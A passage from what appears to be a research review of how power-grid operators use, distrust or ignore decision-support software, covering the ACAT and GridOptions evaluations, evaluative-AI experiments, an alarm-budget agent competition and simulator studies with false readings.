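The researchers conclude that ACAT objectively helped him in the Kanawh–Cabinc and Tannrs–Sorens scenarios, where he cleared the violations with smaller changes to the grid. His action penalty fell by half in Kanawh–Cabinc. Practice may have contributed, because he had already seen the problem, but he scored 285 on a repeat without ACAT, so practice is unlikely to be the whole explanation. The Tannrs–Sorens scenario is better evidence because he used ACAT on his first attempt, with no earlier solution to remember. In both scenarios, he took longer and checked the system more often with ACAT.

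His two runs of the West scenario without ACAT give a rough idea of how much one person's scores on the same problem can vary. His penalty was 77 on the first run and 296 on the repeat. That gap of about 218 points is larger than the reduction in either scenario where ACAT seemed to help, 187 points in one and 76 in the other.

His changes were 145 to 311 points larger with ACAT in the Eastli–Muskng, Olive and near-blackout scenarios. ACAT may have steered him towards heavier remedies than he needed, which would be a mild form of over-reliance. Or he may have known the grid less well during the ACAT runs, because he did them first in all three scenarios. The researchers found no correlation between penalties and the order of the runs, which counts against the second explanation, but a weak correlation would be hard to detect in so few runs.

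The Olive scenario also shows that checking a plan in study mode helps only if the operator then carries out the plan that passed. With ACAT available, the engineer found a solution in study mode that cleared every violation. On the live console he left out one of its steps, switching a reactor, because he was confident that the rest would be enough. The grid ended up further outside its limits than after his run without ACAT.

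### Low trust, and unclear effects on workload

The engineer rated his trust in ACAT after each run with it, and his trust in the operating procedures after each run without it. In five of the seven scenarios, he rated ACAT lower than the procedures on every aspect of trust. On a scale from one to five, his average ratings in those five scenarios ranged from 1.73 to 2.29 for ACAT and from 3.00 to 3.33 for the procedures. His trust in the procedures was only moderate, and he told the researchers that he did not know them well.

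After the first scenario, Eastli–Muskng, he rated ACAT about as highly as the procedures on reliability, competence and understandability, but much lower on faith and personal attachment. By the next run, the first three ratings had dropped sharply and the other two had risen slightly, and all five soon settled. The researchers point out that faith is often the last part of trust to develop. In the Olive scenario, he rated his faith in ACAT and in the procedures both at a low 2.00.

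Of the four statements about understanding ACAT, he rated the one about how it would help with his decisions lowest, at an average of 1.86. The other three averaged between 2.43 and 2.57. Apparently he found it easier to follow what ACAT did than to see how it would help him.

These ratings did not rise in the two scenarios where his penalties fell. The researchers calculated the penalties from his logs, and he had no obvious way of knowing that his solution was better, so the ratings need not mean he was stubborn. He also seems to have been a poor judge of his own work. He gave himself the top mark for performance after every run, including the Olive run in which he left out the reactor.

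The workload results were mixed. The researchers used the NASA Task Load Index, on which people rate mental demand, time pressure, effort and frustration, among other things. The participant's average ratings for those four were low, between 1.29 and 1.86 on a scale from zero to five, and differed little between runs with and without ACAT. In the Kanawh–Cabinc scenario, however, he rated mental demand, time pressure and effort higher with ACAT.

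His heartbeat suggests a somewhat larger effect. The intervals between heartbeats vary less when people are under more mental strain, and their standard deviation is a common measure of this. On this and related measures, the engineer's workload was higher with ACAT in three of the six scenarios with enough data (West, Eastli–Muskng and near-blackout). In the Olive scenario only some of the measures showed a higher workload with ACAT, and in Tannrs–Sorens they conflicted. In Kanawh–Cabinc they indicated more strain without ACAT, the opposite of what he reported.

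Eastli–Muskng and near-blackout were the first two runs, so he may have been under strain because everything was new. The researchers also contradict themselves about near-blackout, listing it among the scenarios with higher workload under ACAT but later describing the heart data from its two runs as similar.

Wenskovitch and colleagues averaged the heart data over all the runs. The operator's heart-rate variability fell between the third and fifth minute with or without ACAT, and started to fall slightly earlier when he had it. They suggest that he was uncomfortable with the tool and was thinking hard about whether its advice was good. If so, distrust caused the extra mental effort, and an operator who trusted the tool enough to act quickly might find the task easier. The experiment can't test this because no participant trusted ACAT.

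### Why he avoided it

The engineer told the researchers that interpreting ACAT's results took him longer than implementing a solution without them. One reason was that ACAT identified places on the grid by bus number, whereas operators know them by substation name, so he had to translate each recommendation before using it. The researchers note that operators would not have time for this in an emergency.

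He also objected to the advice itself. ACAT often proposed cutting off customers, which operators treat as a last resort, and too rarely proposed raising generation. It did not suggest switching lines or starting idle power stations, although both are common remedies. In the researchers' Logan–Sprigg example, this version of ACAT could have proposed cutting off load at Holsto but not starting the generator at Glen L, which comes first. ACAT also left out information that operators need when cutting load, such as reactive power, which affects voltage.

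Finally, he had too little experience with ACAT to judge how reliable it was, and said he wasn't comfortable trusting it. He was also still learning the grid, and attributed his faster times in later runs to knowing the grid better rather than to having seen ACAT's recommendation for the same scenario the day before.

The complaint about time may matter most, as a small calculation shows. Suppose an operator needs *S* seconds to solve a problem alone, and *R* seconds to read, translate and test a recommendation. If the recommendation is usable with probability *p*, and the operator starts from scratch whenever it isn't, then:

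Expected time with the tool = *R* + (1 − *p*)*S*

Using the advice saves time on average only if *p*, the share of advice that is usable, is greater than *R* ÷ *S*, where *R* is the time needed to deal with the advice and *S* is the time needed to solve the problem without it. If, to use invented figures, solving a problem takes 600 seconds and dealing with the advice takes 300, the advice would have to be usable more than half the time. If dealing with the advice takes longer than solving the problem, as the engineer reported, even perfect advice would save no time. It could still lead to a better solution, but an operator under time pressure might reasonably not look at it.

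The calculation also suggests that accuracy and trust are only part of the problem. Replacing the bus numbers with names would lower *R* without making ACAT more accurate. Wenskovitch and colleagues conclude from the trust ratings that transparency may not be enough and that developers should also improve a tool's performance. Their interviews suggest that developers would also have to make the tool's recommendations quicker to use.

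### Was ignoring ACAT a mistake?

The researchers describe the engineer's behaviour as disuse in several scenarios, but they do not report how many recommendations he accepted. Their software logged the equipment he changed, but they did not publish a comparison of those changes with ACAT's proposals. They also focused on his reactions to the advice and examined its quality only where that helped explain what he did. Readers therefore cannot calculate an under-reliance rate.

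Some of the rejections were clearly right. The researchers report that he resolved every scenario without cutting off customers, so turning down ACAT's load-shedding advice spared those customers a blackout. Of the published grid experiments, this one comes closest to testing how a trained person responds to poor machine-learning advice. Nobody planted the errors, but he repeatedly received bad advice and did not follow it.

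That is mildly reassuring about over-reliance, but the error was easy to spot because the manual in front of him reserves load shedding for the worst cases. He also knew he was testing a new system. He might have missed a subtler flaw in ACAT's advice, as participants in the emissions study by Beck and colleagues often did.

Ignoring advice because it takes too long to read is a different problem. Some of that advice may have been good, and an operator who never looked at it would count as under-relying on the tool. But the decision would be sensible given how the tool presented its results, and a manager who told operators to trust ACAT more would be addressing the wrong problem.

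The Tannrs–Sorens and Kanawh–Cabinc scenarios are the most likely cases of a real loss from ignoring good advice, since the engineer did better with ACAT but continued to distrust it. Yet if ACAT caused the improvement, he must have used it there. Wenskovitch and colleagues attribute the small differences between runs with and without ACAT partly to his tendency to disregard it. Both explanations could be true if he used ACAT in some scenarios and ignored it in others, but the researchers would need a record of each decision to show that. At most, the two scenarios suggest what he may have lost by ignoring the tool elsewhere.

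The engineer's background makes it even harder to apply the results to operators. Anderson and colleagues (2024) describe engineers as the group that welcomes new tools. If so, a career operator might have given ACAT even less of a chance. But they also report that operators treat customer load as "just a tool" for keeping the wider grid running, while engineers care more about avoiding customer interruptions. An operator might therefore have objected less to ACAT's load shedding, and followed some advice that the engineer was right to reject. Operators also know their own grid far better than the engineer knew the test grid, so they would need less advice on familiar problems.

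All of this comes from one engineer. Another might have had more patience with the bus numbers or less confidence in his own plans, and with only one participant, the experiment can't show which reactions were typical. This engineer's complaints about the design are more likely to apply to others than his ratings or times, because anyone who knows substations by name would have to translate the bus numbers. The researchers planned a larger study with several engineers.

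### The 2023 results

Anderson, Jefferson and colleagues (2023) published the next results in *Human-Centric Contingency Analysis Metrics for Evaluating Operator Performance and Trust*. Their main contribution is a set of penalty scores like those above. They based the violation scores on Weber's law, the psychological principle that the smallest change people notice is proportional to the starting amount. To demonstrate the scores, they ran experiments with a recommender of the same type as ACAT on the same 118-bus grid. Participants reduced the total system penalty in 85% of scenarios by taking remedial action.

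Two further results use a penalty for continuous actions, which adjust an amount rather than switch something on or off. By this measure, a person working with the recommender did as well as or better than the participant without it in 57% of scenarios. The two together did better than the recommender alone in 83%.

It is unclear how many people took part. The abstract refers to "operations engineering staff" and to participants in the plural, but it compares the team's scores with those of "the participant". There is good reason to suspect that the results come at least partly from the 2022 experiment, because the 2022 researchers took their penalty formulas from an earlier version of this paper, which was already under review, and the two papers share most of their authors.

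The percentages also fit. Four scenarios out of seven is 57%, and five out of six is 83%. In the 2022 data, the engineer's action penalty with ACAT was lower than on his first run without it in three scenarios and equal to his repeat run in a fourth, the West scenario, which makes four out of seven. The match is not proof, because the 2022 scores also include switching actions. The 85% figure also fits less well, since six out of seven is closer to 86%. Still, it would be unwise to count the 2023 paper as independent confirmation of the earlier one.

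The 57% is also weaker evidence than it sounds. If it does stand for four scenarios out of seven, tossing a coin for each scenario would do at least that well half the time. The figure also counts ties in the team's favour, so it could include scenarios in which the recommender made no difference because someone ignored it and entered the same solution in both runs.

The 83% figure is more directly relevant to whether people were right to reject the advice. In most scenarios, the plan a person settled on with the tool's help disturbed the grid less than the tool's own plan. By that measure, people were usually right not to carry out ACAT's recommendations unchanged. However, the measure covers only the size of the adjustments, not whether each plan also cleared the violation.

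## The view that the form of the advice decides how it is used

ACAT gave the PNNL engineer one plan for each problem, which he could accept or reject. Researchers at TenneT, the company that runs the Dutch high-voltage grid, think this format encourages both over-reliance and under-reliance. Operators may accept a plan they like without considering anything else, and they get no further help if they dislike it. The researchers' tool, GridOptions, shows several plans side by side with the strengths and weaknesses of each, and the operator chooses.

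Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues (2025), in *User Experience Evaluation of an AI-Based Decision-Support Tool*, write that this approach "mitigates issues of over and under-reliance". TenneT, RTE and their partners make the same claim in *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*. Both groups cite a proposal by the computer scientist Tim Miller for this claim, but no experiment on operators.

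### Evidence instead of a recommendation

Miller (2023) asks readers of *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* to imagine two friends with excellent judgement, Bluster and Prudence. Bluster always tells you what to do and then justifies it, even when unsure. Prudence asks what you are thinking of doing and gives you evidence for and against it, but never an answer. At one of Miller's talks, three people out of more than 100 preferred Bluster. Miller argues that most decision tools work like Bluster, and calls tools that work like Prudence "evaluative AI".

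The argument depends on fixation, the habit of collecting support for one idea and neglecting the others. A single recommendation gives people something to fixate on. An explanation may not help, because it usually consists of reasons why the tool's answer is right and the alternatives are wrong.

Miller's most useful evidence comes from a study of trainee anaesthetists by Rudolph (2003). Those who fixated on their first idea did poorly, but those who kept an open mind about every possibility did not do much better. Trainees who jumped to a conclusion and then looked for evidence against it made the best decisions. If Greitzer and Podmore are right that grid operators also start from one plausible solution, operators might gain more from seeing the weak points of that solution than from seeing a list of alternatives.

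Miller cautions that people who ignore recommendations may ignore evidence too, and that weighing evidence will probably take more mental effort than reading an answer. The approach suits infrequent decisions with serious consequences and enough time to explore. Planning the next day's grid operations fits that description much better than clearing an overload within minutes.

### How GridOptions produces its options

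GridOptions proposes changes to how lines connect inside substations to relieve congestion, which occurs when lines carry more power than they safely can. A substation's lines meet at metal bars called busbars, and a switch called a coupler joins one busbar to another. Opening a coupler splits the substation in two and pushes power onto other routes. This costs almost nothing compared with paying power stations to change their output, but there are far too many combinations of switch settings for an operator to try by hand.

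Viebahn, Kop and colleagues, in *GridOptions Tool*, describe the first version, which covered nine substations in a crowded part of the Dutch 110-kilovolt grid. Operators use it the evening before, when they check whether the next day's forecast is safe. The software works in five steps:

1. It estimates the flow on every line for each allowed layout and each time step of the next day, including what would happen if any one element failed. No layout may have more than three open couplers.
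2. It keeps layouts that stay within the limits, with preference for those that stay safe longest, so that operators need not switch often.
3. It joins layouts into strategies, each of which specifies the layout for every time step of the day.
4. It groups similar strategies by the substations they affect and picks a few from each group, usually 20 to 30 in all.
5. It recalculates the flows for these with the simulator that TenneT already uses, and sends the results to a dashboard.

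In the third step, the software searches for the strategy with the lowest total cost:

Cost of a strategy = sum over the day of (*w*₁*c*₁ + *w*₂*c*₂ + *w*₃*c*₃ + *w*₄*c*₄ + *w*₅*c*₅)

The five *c* terms measure the line loading in normal conditions, the worst loading after a single failure, how often the layout changes, how many couplers are open and how much switching each change needs. The *w* terms are weights that set how much each measure matters. The software draws many sets of weights at random, rather than using weights chosen by the developers, and finds the best strategies for each set. One option may therefore have the lowest loading, and another may need hardly any switching.

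The dashboard starts with the default strategy, in which every coupler stays closed, and marks overloaded hours in yellow or red. The operator can add other strategies to the table, compare their loadings and switching hour by hour, and open a drawing of each substation. Relatively simple strategies often cut the loading on congested lines by 10 to 20%.

Although its developers call GridOptions AI-based, this version contained no trained model. It relied on exhaustive calculation and search, and the developers listed machine learning as a way to speed it up later. It also differs from Prudence in that the operator picks from strategies the software has already selected, and the dashboard could not yet calculate the effects of the operator's own idea. The developers did compare new strategies with the ones operators already knew.

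TenneT also chose not to show operators 20 to 30 new strategies every evening. The calculation took too long, and the developers feared cognitive overload, since operators have to understand an unfamiliar strategy thoroughly before using it. The first deployment used a fixed shortlist, which the software tested against each day's forecast. The team planned to update the list perhaps once a month, after going through new strategies with the operators. Using a fixed list was probably sensible, but it makes the claim about format harder to test. Operators may handle GridOptions well because they know the strategies on the list, and they might do just as well if it showed them one familiar strategy at a time.

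Operators also reject plans for reasons that the five measures don't capture. Westerbeck, Merz and colleagues (2026), in *Constraints for real world transmission topology optimization in transmission grids*, showed operators proposed layouts and asked whether they would switch to them and, if not, why. They then turned the answers into rules for the software. This addresses rejection by improving the content of the advice, whatever its format. Groeneveld, Muñoz and colleagues (2026), in *Exact and Evolutionary Algorithms for Sequential Multi-Objective Transmission Topology Planning*, also study the trade-offs, using four measures that include the time the grid spends away from its reference layout.

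### The evaluation with TenneT's operators

Viebahn, Ayedh and colleagues tested GridOptions in the control room with all eight senior operators who use it. Each operator filled in a questionnaire about trust and acceptance, then did 11 small tasks with the tool. The researchers had a list of the correct actions for each task and recorded whether the operator completed it alone, needed help or failed.

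None of the eight operators failed a task. Four completed all 11 without help, two had a question about the substation drawings at the end, and the other two asked for help more often. Three of the eight came back for a second session, where the researchers recorded them doing a few broader tasks. The researchers chose two for their excellent results in the first session, so that unfamiliarity with the tool would not affect the measurements, and added one weaker performer as a check.

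| Measure | Score out of 100 | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Task success | 90 | 8 |
| Trust | 69.2 | 8 |
| Workload (lower is better) | 0.0 | 3 |
| Usability | 91.7 | 3 |
| Match between expected and actual use | 100 | 3 |
| Consistency between operators | 99.3 | 3 |

The task success score shows that operators could find their way around the tool, but it does not measure how well they chose between strategies. The trust score is moderate. In the answers behind it, the operators reported little experience with AI tools and were neutral about relying on them, but positive about their potential. They received the tool more warmly than ACAT was received, and the group was larger and made up of real operators. However, these operators had helped to shape the tool, and TenneT staff both built and evaluated it.

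A workload of zero is surprising for a tool meant to keep operators using their own judgement. Miller expected evaluative AI to demand more thought, and the researchers note that people who doubt an AI would be expected to check it more when testing it. The tasks may have been easy. All three operators also took the same steps in the same order, looking at the default strategy, finding the overloaded hours, opening the alternatives and picking the best one. The only variation was that they sometimes skipped the substation drawing because they already knew which switches to use.

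The researchers say the test included no situation in which the AI gave "a less ideal solution", so it could not show whether operators would follow bad advice. It also gives no under-reliance rate, because there is no record of good options that operators turned down. The claim that GridOptions reduces both errors rests on Miller's reasoning about design. The researchers suggest testing poor solutions and more stressful conditions next.

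### One recommendation or evidence for every option

The closest tests of this view used members of the public. Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, asked 302 people to judge whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. Each person judged 12 houses with help from a model, and the researchers chose the houses so that the model was wrong about half of them. One group saw the model's prediction and the evidence behind it. Another saw the evidence for and against all three price bands, with no prediction. A third saw only the evidence for the predicted band, without being told which band it was.

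| What participants saw | Agreed with the model when it was wrong | Disagreed with the model when it was right |
|---|---|---|
| Prediction and its evidence | 73.9% | 17.8% |
| Evidence for all three bands | 53.3% | 24.4% |
| Evidence for the predicted band, unnamed | 54.2% | 41.3% |

Compared with a plain recommendation, showing evidence for every option cut agreement with wrong predictions by about 21 percentage points but raised disagreement with right ones by about seven. It took no longer, and people's confidence matched their accuracy slightly better. This is the best experimental support for TenneT's view, although it contradicts the claim that the format reduces both over-reliance and under-reliance.

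The figures also overstate reliance in the two groups that never saw a prediction. Someone in those groups whose answer matched a wrong prediction may just have made the same mistake as the model. Le and colleagues had no group working without AI, so the size of this effect is unknown.

Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how often the tool is wrong. Let *w* be the share of wrong predictions, and suppose that both errors do equal harm. Evidence for every option then does less harm overall if:

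20.6*w* > 6.6(1 − *w*), or *w* > 0.24

So the tool would have to be wrong about a quarter of the time, and a utility would be unlikely to install one that unreliable. If it were wrong 2% of the time, following a wrong recommendation would have to do about 16 times as much harm as rejecting a good one. That is possible on a grid, where a bad remedy can overload another line and an operator who rejects a good remedy can often find an alternative. But people would probably behave differently with a tool that was nearly always right, so the calculation is only a rough guide.

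Participants also followed misleading evidence. One house had a high price, but all the evidence favoured a medium price and there was strong evidence against a high one. All the participants who saw this evidence chose medium.

Kornowicz (2024) got a less encouraging result in *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*. 375 people in Germany estimated how likely each of four strangers was to earn more than the median income, based on 20 facts such as age and education. Some worked alone, some saw a model's estimate, and some could press buttons to see the evidence for and against. This last design is closer to Miller's idea than Le's design, which always showed the evidence.

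Kornowicz scored the estimates by their average squared error. Lower is better, and always answering 50% would score 0.25. People with the buttons scored 0.230, people working alone 0.200 and people who saw only the model's estimate 0.173. The differences were not statistically significant, so the buttons may not have made people worse, but there is no sign that they helped. People with the buttons also took about 52 seconds per estimate, compared with 41 for those who saw only the model's estimate. Only 57 of the 91 people with the buttons opened the evidence in every round, which is the problem Miller feared. Kornowicz did not report separate follow rates for right and wrong advice.

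When participants later described how they had made their decisions, 92% of those working alone mentioned at least one of the facts about the person, compared with 55% of those with the buttons. Le and colleagues similarly found that people who saw evidence for every price band relied more on that evidence than on their own knowledge. This may help people who know little about house prices, but it could do harm in a control room, where the operator's own knowledge of the grid is the main protection against bad advice.

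GridOptions may do better than the experiments suggest. Its evidence consists of line loadings from a simulator that operators already use, and they understand these much better than the public understands a chart of statistical weights. Operators also have a professional duty to look at the evidence. But nobody has yet run an experiment to test whether these differences matter.

### Early and late suggestions

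The timing of a suggestion may matter as much as the number of options. Layton, Smith and McCoy (1994) tested this in *Design of a Cooperative Problem-Solving System for En-Route Flight Planning* with 30 airline pilots, who averaged 9,300 hours of commercial flying. The pilots had to decide whether and how to reroute a flight in response to problems such as storms. All of them could draw routes on a map, and the computer calculated each route's fuel and arrival time.

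Ten pilots had only this drawing tool. Another ten could also ask the computer for the shortest route within limits they set on turbulence and rain. The last ten had both tools, and the computer also showed them a suggested route as soon as the case began.

In the third of the four cases, the software suggested a poor plan because it treated the weather forecast as certain. Layton and colleagues included the case to see whether an automatic suggestion would stop pilots from using their own knowledge that forecasts can be wrong. Smith, McCoy and colleagues report in *An Empirical Evaluation of Graphical Interfaces to Support Flight Planning* that one of the designs led four times as many pilots to accept a poor plan. This was presumably the design with the automatic suggestion, since the case was built to test it. With ten pilots per design, the ratio is at most eight pilots against two, so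 its exact size means little.

An early suggestion may displace the kind of reasoning one pilot did in an earlier case. He had only the drawing tool, and while sketching a route south of a storm, he left room in case the storm moved further south than forecast, which the software did not do.

GridOptions has a similar weakness, because every strategy on the dashboard depends on the same forecast. Its developers acknowledge that day-ahead data usually contain errors and want to check strategies against real-time data as well. If the forecast is badly wrong, all the strategies may be wrong together, and comparing them would not reveal the error. However, operators look at the default strategy and find the overloads before they open the alternatives, so they have at least thought about the problem before they see any solutions.

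Delaying advice further has drawbacks. Kornowicz describes an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues (2021) in which people saw recommendations only on request or after a wait. They followed fewer wrong recommendations, but their overall performance did not improve. Le and colleagues cite studies in which radiologists were less likely to use an AI's advice if they had made their own assessment first, even when the AI was more accurate. Experts who have already made up their minds may be hard to persuade, and this could be a bigger problem in a control room than among members of the public.

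### Warnings with a limited budget

Some of the RTE researchers who warned about deskilling have proposed a different change to the form of advice. Nobody can supervise an automated system closely all the time, so Marot, Donnot and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to run a power network with trust*, propose that a software agent manage the grid's overloads and send the operator an alarm in advance when it has low confidence in its own actions. The operator could then concentrate on the moments when the agent is likely to fail.

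An agent that sent alarms constantly would be useless, so the researchers gave each agent an "attention budget" of at most three points. Each alarm uses one point, and the agent regains 1.5 points per day while it stays silent. An agent with no points left must wait 16 hours to send another alarm.

They tested the idea in a 2021 competition that attracted 100 participants, who submitted agents to run part of the 118-bus test grid through 24 simulated weeks. An opponent program disconnected lines at random times. The alarms made up 30% of an agent's score, and the cost of running the grid made up the other 70%. An agent got the full 100 alarm points for a week without a blackout and lost 200 points for a blackout without a valid alarm. If it sent a valid alarm and the grid still failed, its score depended on the warning time *L*, in minutes:

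Alarm score = 100 × *F* × [1 − ((*L* − 35) ÷ 25)²]

*F* is 1 if the alarm named the right one of three regions, and about 0.67 if it did not. The best warning time was 35 minutes, which the researchers considered long enough for an operator to study the problem. Alarms less than 10 minutes ahead were too late to count, and those more than an hour ahead were too vague. For example, an alarm 20 minutes ahead that named the wrong region scored about 43. (The formula as printed appears to lack the square, but the scores listed for the two best agents fit only the squared version.)

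The two best agents each got through 16 of the 24 weeks without a blackout. The winner sent a valid alarm before five of its eight blackouts, and the runner-up before four of its eight. Judging by the individual scores, only one of these nine alarms appears to have named the right region, while guessing among three regions would get about three right. Marot and colleagues conclude that the agents were not yet trustworthy enough.

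The large majority of alarms were not followed by a blackout. The winning agent sent about 0.63 alarms per day over roughly 132 simulated days, or about 83 alarms in total, which is around 17 for each blackout it foresaw. Some of the others may have marked real trouble that the agent then escaped, but an operator would still have had to investigate them. The operator might eventually switch the alarms off, as in Cassiadoro and colleagues' example of an operator who disables a warning after false alarms.

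A further test by the researchers suggests that warnings get harder to produce as agents improve. They added a simple alarm rule to an agent that never acted and to one that searched for remedies. The rule gave a successful alarm in 14 of 24 month-long scenarios for the passive agent, but in only 10 for the active one. When they extended the rule to simulate the loss of further lines, the figures rose to 21 and 13. Overloads on an unmanaged grid clearly signal a coming blackout, but a capable agent fixes the obvious problems and fails for more complicated reasons.

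No human operators took part in the competition. The software represented the operator's attention as a number, which fell by the same amount whether or not an alarm was useful. The competition therefore tested whether agents can send timely alarms, but not whether people would respond to them well. The nearest evidence from people is an experiment by Ma and colleagues (2023), which Kornowicz summarises. Participants saw the AI's recommendation only when it was likely to be right, and as a result they relied less on wrong advice.

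Warnings could also lead to omission errors like those of Skitka's students, because an operator who gets used to reliable alarms may take silence to mean that all is well. The winning agent gave no valid warning before three of its eight blackouts.

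## Do trained grid operators notice wrong information in a simulator?

No published study appears to have deliberately given grid operators wrong recommendations, from machine learning or any other software, to see whether they noticed. People disagree about whether operators would follow wrong advice or distrust it, starting with how much expertise protects them. In other fields, automation bias is weaker when experts work within their specialty, but it doesn't disappear.

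The closest evidence comes from simulators in which operators encountered false instrument readings, unfamiliar analysis tools and, in one case, a wrong plan that appeared by accident. None of this information came from a machine-learning recommender.

### How experts recognise a problem

In Klein's model of recognition-primed decision making, which Greitzer and Podmore adapted for the grid, an expert's first idea comes from recognising a pattern. The operator notices cues, such as falling voltages in one area, that fit a familiar pattern, such as an approaching voltage collapse. The pattern brings to mind an explanation and an action that has worked before. The operator then tests that action by imagining the result, using rules of thumb about how electricity behaves.

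Operators can catch bad advice by comparing it with rules of thumb and by checking their data for consistency. One rule of thumb is that lowering generation at the sending end of an overloaded line and raising it at the receiving end will relieve the line, so a recommendation to do the opposite should look wrong at once. A consistency check might be whether the power flowing into a bus equals the power flowing out. Greitzer and Podmore analysed a restoration exercise, scripted with help from industry experts, in which a breaker was open while its indicator read closed. The operators in the script discussed a voltage mismatch and sent someone to inspect the breaker. The script illustrates how such a check can work, but not how often real operators would make it.

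The same process can also let wrong advice through, because experienced operators may barely question advice that resembles their usual remedy. They judge the direction of a change better than its size, so they might correctly see that a recommendation would relieve one line but miss that the change is large enough to overload another. In an unfamiliar situation, no pattern fits and operators have to work out a diagnosis, which takes time.

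Experience can make abnormal readings look normal. *Human Factors for Situation Assessment in Power Grid Operations* (Guttromson, Greitzer and colleagues, 2007) draws on phone transcripts from the North American blackout of August 2003 and interviews about it. Operators and the coordinators who oversee them sometimes treated readings outside the usual limits as normal because such readings were common, although the condition was fairly serious. They also phoned neighbouring control rooms to confirm what was happening, often asking for facts that their own displays could have shown. These were real events, not simulations, and the operators had no recommender, but the findings suggest that operators can check their information diligently and still accept an abnormal value.

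If the model is right, expertise should protect operators better against advice that clashes with a familiar pattern than against advice that resembles a good remedy but is wrong because of some detail of the grid that day.

### Training with false readings

Investigators listed operators' poor awareness of the grid's condition among the causes of the 2003 Northeast blackout. In Kentucky Living's *New Tricks For Training Grid Watchdogs*, Jeff Dagle, an engineer at Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, recalls that the US Department of Energy then asked the laboratory to investigate operator training. His team was surprised to learn that training simulators did not normally include bad data.

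AREVA T&D, a simulator supplier, worked with PNNL to make it possible to insert false readings. Dagle (2006) writes in *Partial Panel Operator Training* that the aim was to make operators lose track of the grid's true condition so that they could learn to recognise and respond to the problem.

A PNNL press release, *New system trains good grid operators with bad data* (2006), describes a trial with experienced operators from the Bonneville Power Administration, which runs much of the high-voltage grid in the Pacific Northwest. The operators worked a simulated shift with malfunctioning instruments or fake signals from hackers, took a cybersecurity course, and then worked another simulated shift.

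Dagle said operators troubleshot faster and were better at finding new courses of action once they knew that bad data was a real possibility. Their responses varied widely. PNNL published no figures with this announcement, so we can't tell how many operators noticed a false reading before the course, or how quickly. They may also have improved because they had practised, or because the course's subject led them to expect false signals.

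Still, experience alone does not seem to have been enough, since these operators were seasoned and the training apparently helped. Being aware that the information could be wrong may matter as much as knowing the grid. That would fit the AutoCAMS result, in which students who had seen one failure made fewer errors later.

Operators who check should find wrong advice easier to catch than a false reading, because they can often compare advice with correct readings but have to find a contradiction between instruments to expose a false reading. However, a machine-learning tool could also take in the false readings, and its advice would then agree with the faulty screen.

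*Improving Grid Resilience through Informed Decision-Making (IGRID)* (Burnham, Hannigan and Reno, 2015), a presentation from the US government's Sandia National Laboratories, reports utilities' concern that faulty data can be hard to tell from good data. Pacific Northwest National Laboratory's *Enabling Situation Awareness* (2017) recommends that operators not be solely responsible for spotting cyberattacks. They need clear statements about an attack's effects and set procedures for talking to the engineers who maintain the control systems.

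### Seven operators and two new tools

*Experimental Evaluation of Electric Power Grid Visualization Tools in the EIOC* (Greitzer, Podmore and colleagues, 2009) reports a test of whether PNNL's own tools helped operators understand a simulated grid. Graphical contingency analysis uses a map instead of the usual table to show which lines each possible failure would overload. The phasor state estimator uses precisely timed measurements of voltage and current to help operators judge whether the data from the field are reliable. Neither tool recommended an action.

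The participants were seven professionals from three utilities in Washington State, most of them system operators. All seven took part in both experiments, and in each, some had the new tool and the others had only standard tools. They worked on a laptop connected to a simulated grid and explained their thinking aloud. Two experts later watched the recordings and rated how quickly and correctly each person recognised the situation, found the relevant cues, explained the problem and acted on it.

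The table gives the p-value for the difference between people with and without each tool, calculated separately from each expert's ratings.

| What the experts rated | Contingency map, expert 1 | Contingency map, expert 2 | State estimator, expert 1 | State estimator, expert 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recognising the situation | 0.096 | 0.72 | 0.079 | 0.35 |
| Finding the relevant cues | 0.28 | 0.72 | 0.079 | 0.47 |
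| Explaining the problem | 0.24 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.47 |
| Acting on it | 0.24 | 0.86 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| Overall | 0.17 | 1.00 | 0.19 | 0.35 |

People with the contingency map had lower median ratings in all four areas, and people with the state estimator had higher ones. But the second expert's ratings very slightly favoured the map, so the two experts disagreed on the direction of its effect. The researchers combined the ratings for speed and correctness and published no separate times or error counts, so it is unclear whether either tool made people faster or more accurate.

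Seven people were too few to settle the question. Suppose four had a tool and three did not, and all four outscored all three. There are 35 ways to choose which three people come last, so chance alone would separate the groups completely, in either direction, two times in 35, or about 6%. By this calculation, even a perfect result would miss the usual 5% threshold.

The state estimator is the more relevant tool here because it is meant to help people catch bad data. Participants said it helped them identify a false indication, but the researchers did not report how many people caught one with or without it. The state estimator experiment also came second, when participants may have been more comfortable with new tools.

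The detailed accounts of two participants in the contingency experiment are more informative about expertise than the ratings. Participant 5, who did not have the map, closed the standard table after a few seconds and later said it was hard to know what the table meant. Participant 5 missed the most dangerous contingency, the loss of both lines between the Farlie and Grange stations, and worried about losing the generator at Farlie. But Participant 5 had used this simulated grid before and knew its weak points. The operator started two idle generators and cut some load, which also protected the grid against the loss of the two lines. No other participant left the grid as secure.

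Participant 6 had the map and correctly identified the worst contingency. To prepare for it, the operator lowered Farlie's output from 900 to 600 megawatts, raised Doyle's from 357 to 550 and imported 300. This reduced the overloads that losing the Farlie–Grange lines would cause, but the line from Baker to Amus would still have carried about 150% of its limit. The plan would also have created a new overload of about 130% on another line. Participant 6 had seen spare capacity on Doyle's high-voltage lines, but did not know this grid well enough to realize that more output from Doyle could overload lower-voltage lines. The operator had also avoided starting gas turbines, because starting them in a previous job had always raised questions.

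Participant 6 had correct information and a sensible general rule, but still chose a partly bad remedy. If a recommender had proposed raising Doyle's output, this operator would probably have agreed. Participant 5, who had learned how power flows through that grid, might have objected. Two people can't establish a pattern, but the comparison suggests that knowing the specific network may protect operators from bad advice more than general experience does.

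Simulators can also make operators unusually alert. Participant 5 cut off customers and later decided this was unnecessary, explaining that in a simulator "you know some thing is going to happen". Greitzer and colleagues attribute this to training exercises, which usually put operators into extreme emergencies. An operator who expects trouble may catch wrong information that they would miss on a quiet night shift, but may also act too soon.

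### Six operators and an accidental wrong plan

One operator in a Sandia experiment received a wrong plan by mistake. Burnham, Stamber and colleagues (2016), in *Improving Grid Resilience through Informed Decision-making (IGRID)*, studied Green Mountain Power, the largest electric utility in Vermont. Its operators run a distribution grid, the lower-voltage network that delivers power to homes and businesses, and much of their difficult work is restoring supply after a fault. Restoration software can find the fault, isolate it and propose a switching sequence to restore power. The software was not a machine-learning recommender, but operators faced a similar choice because they could accept or reject its plan.

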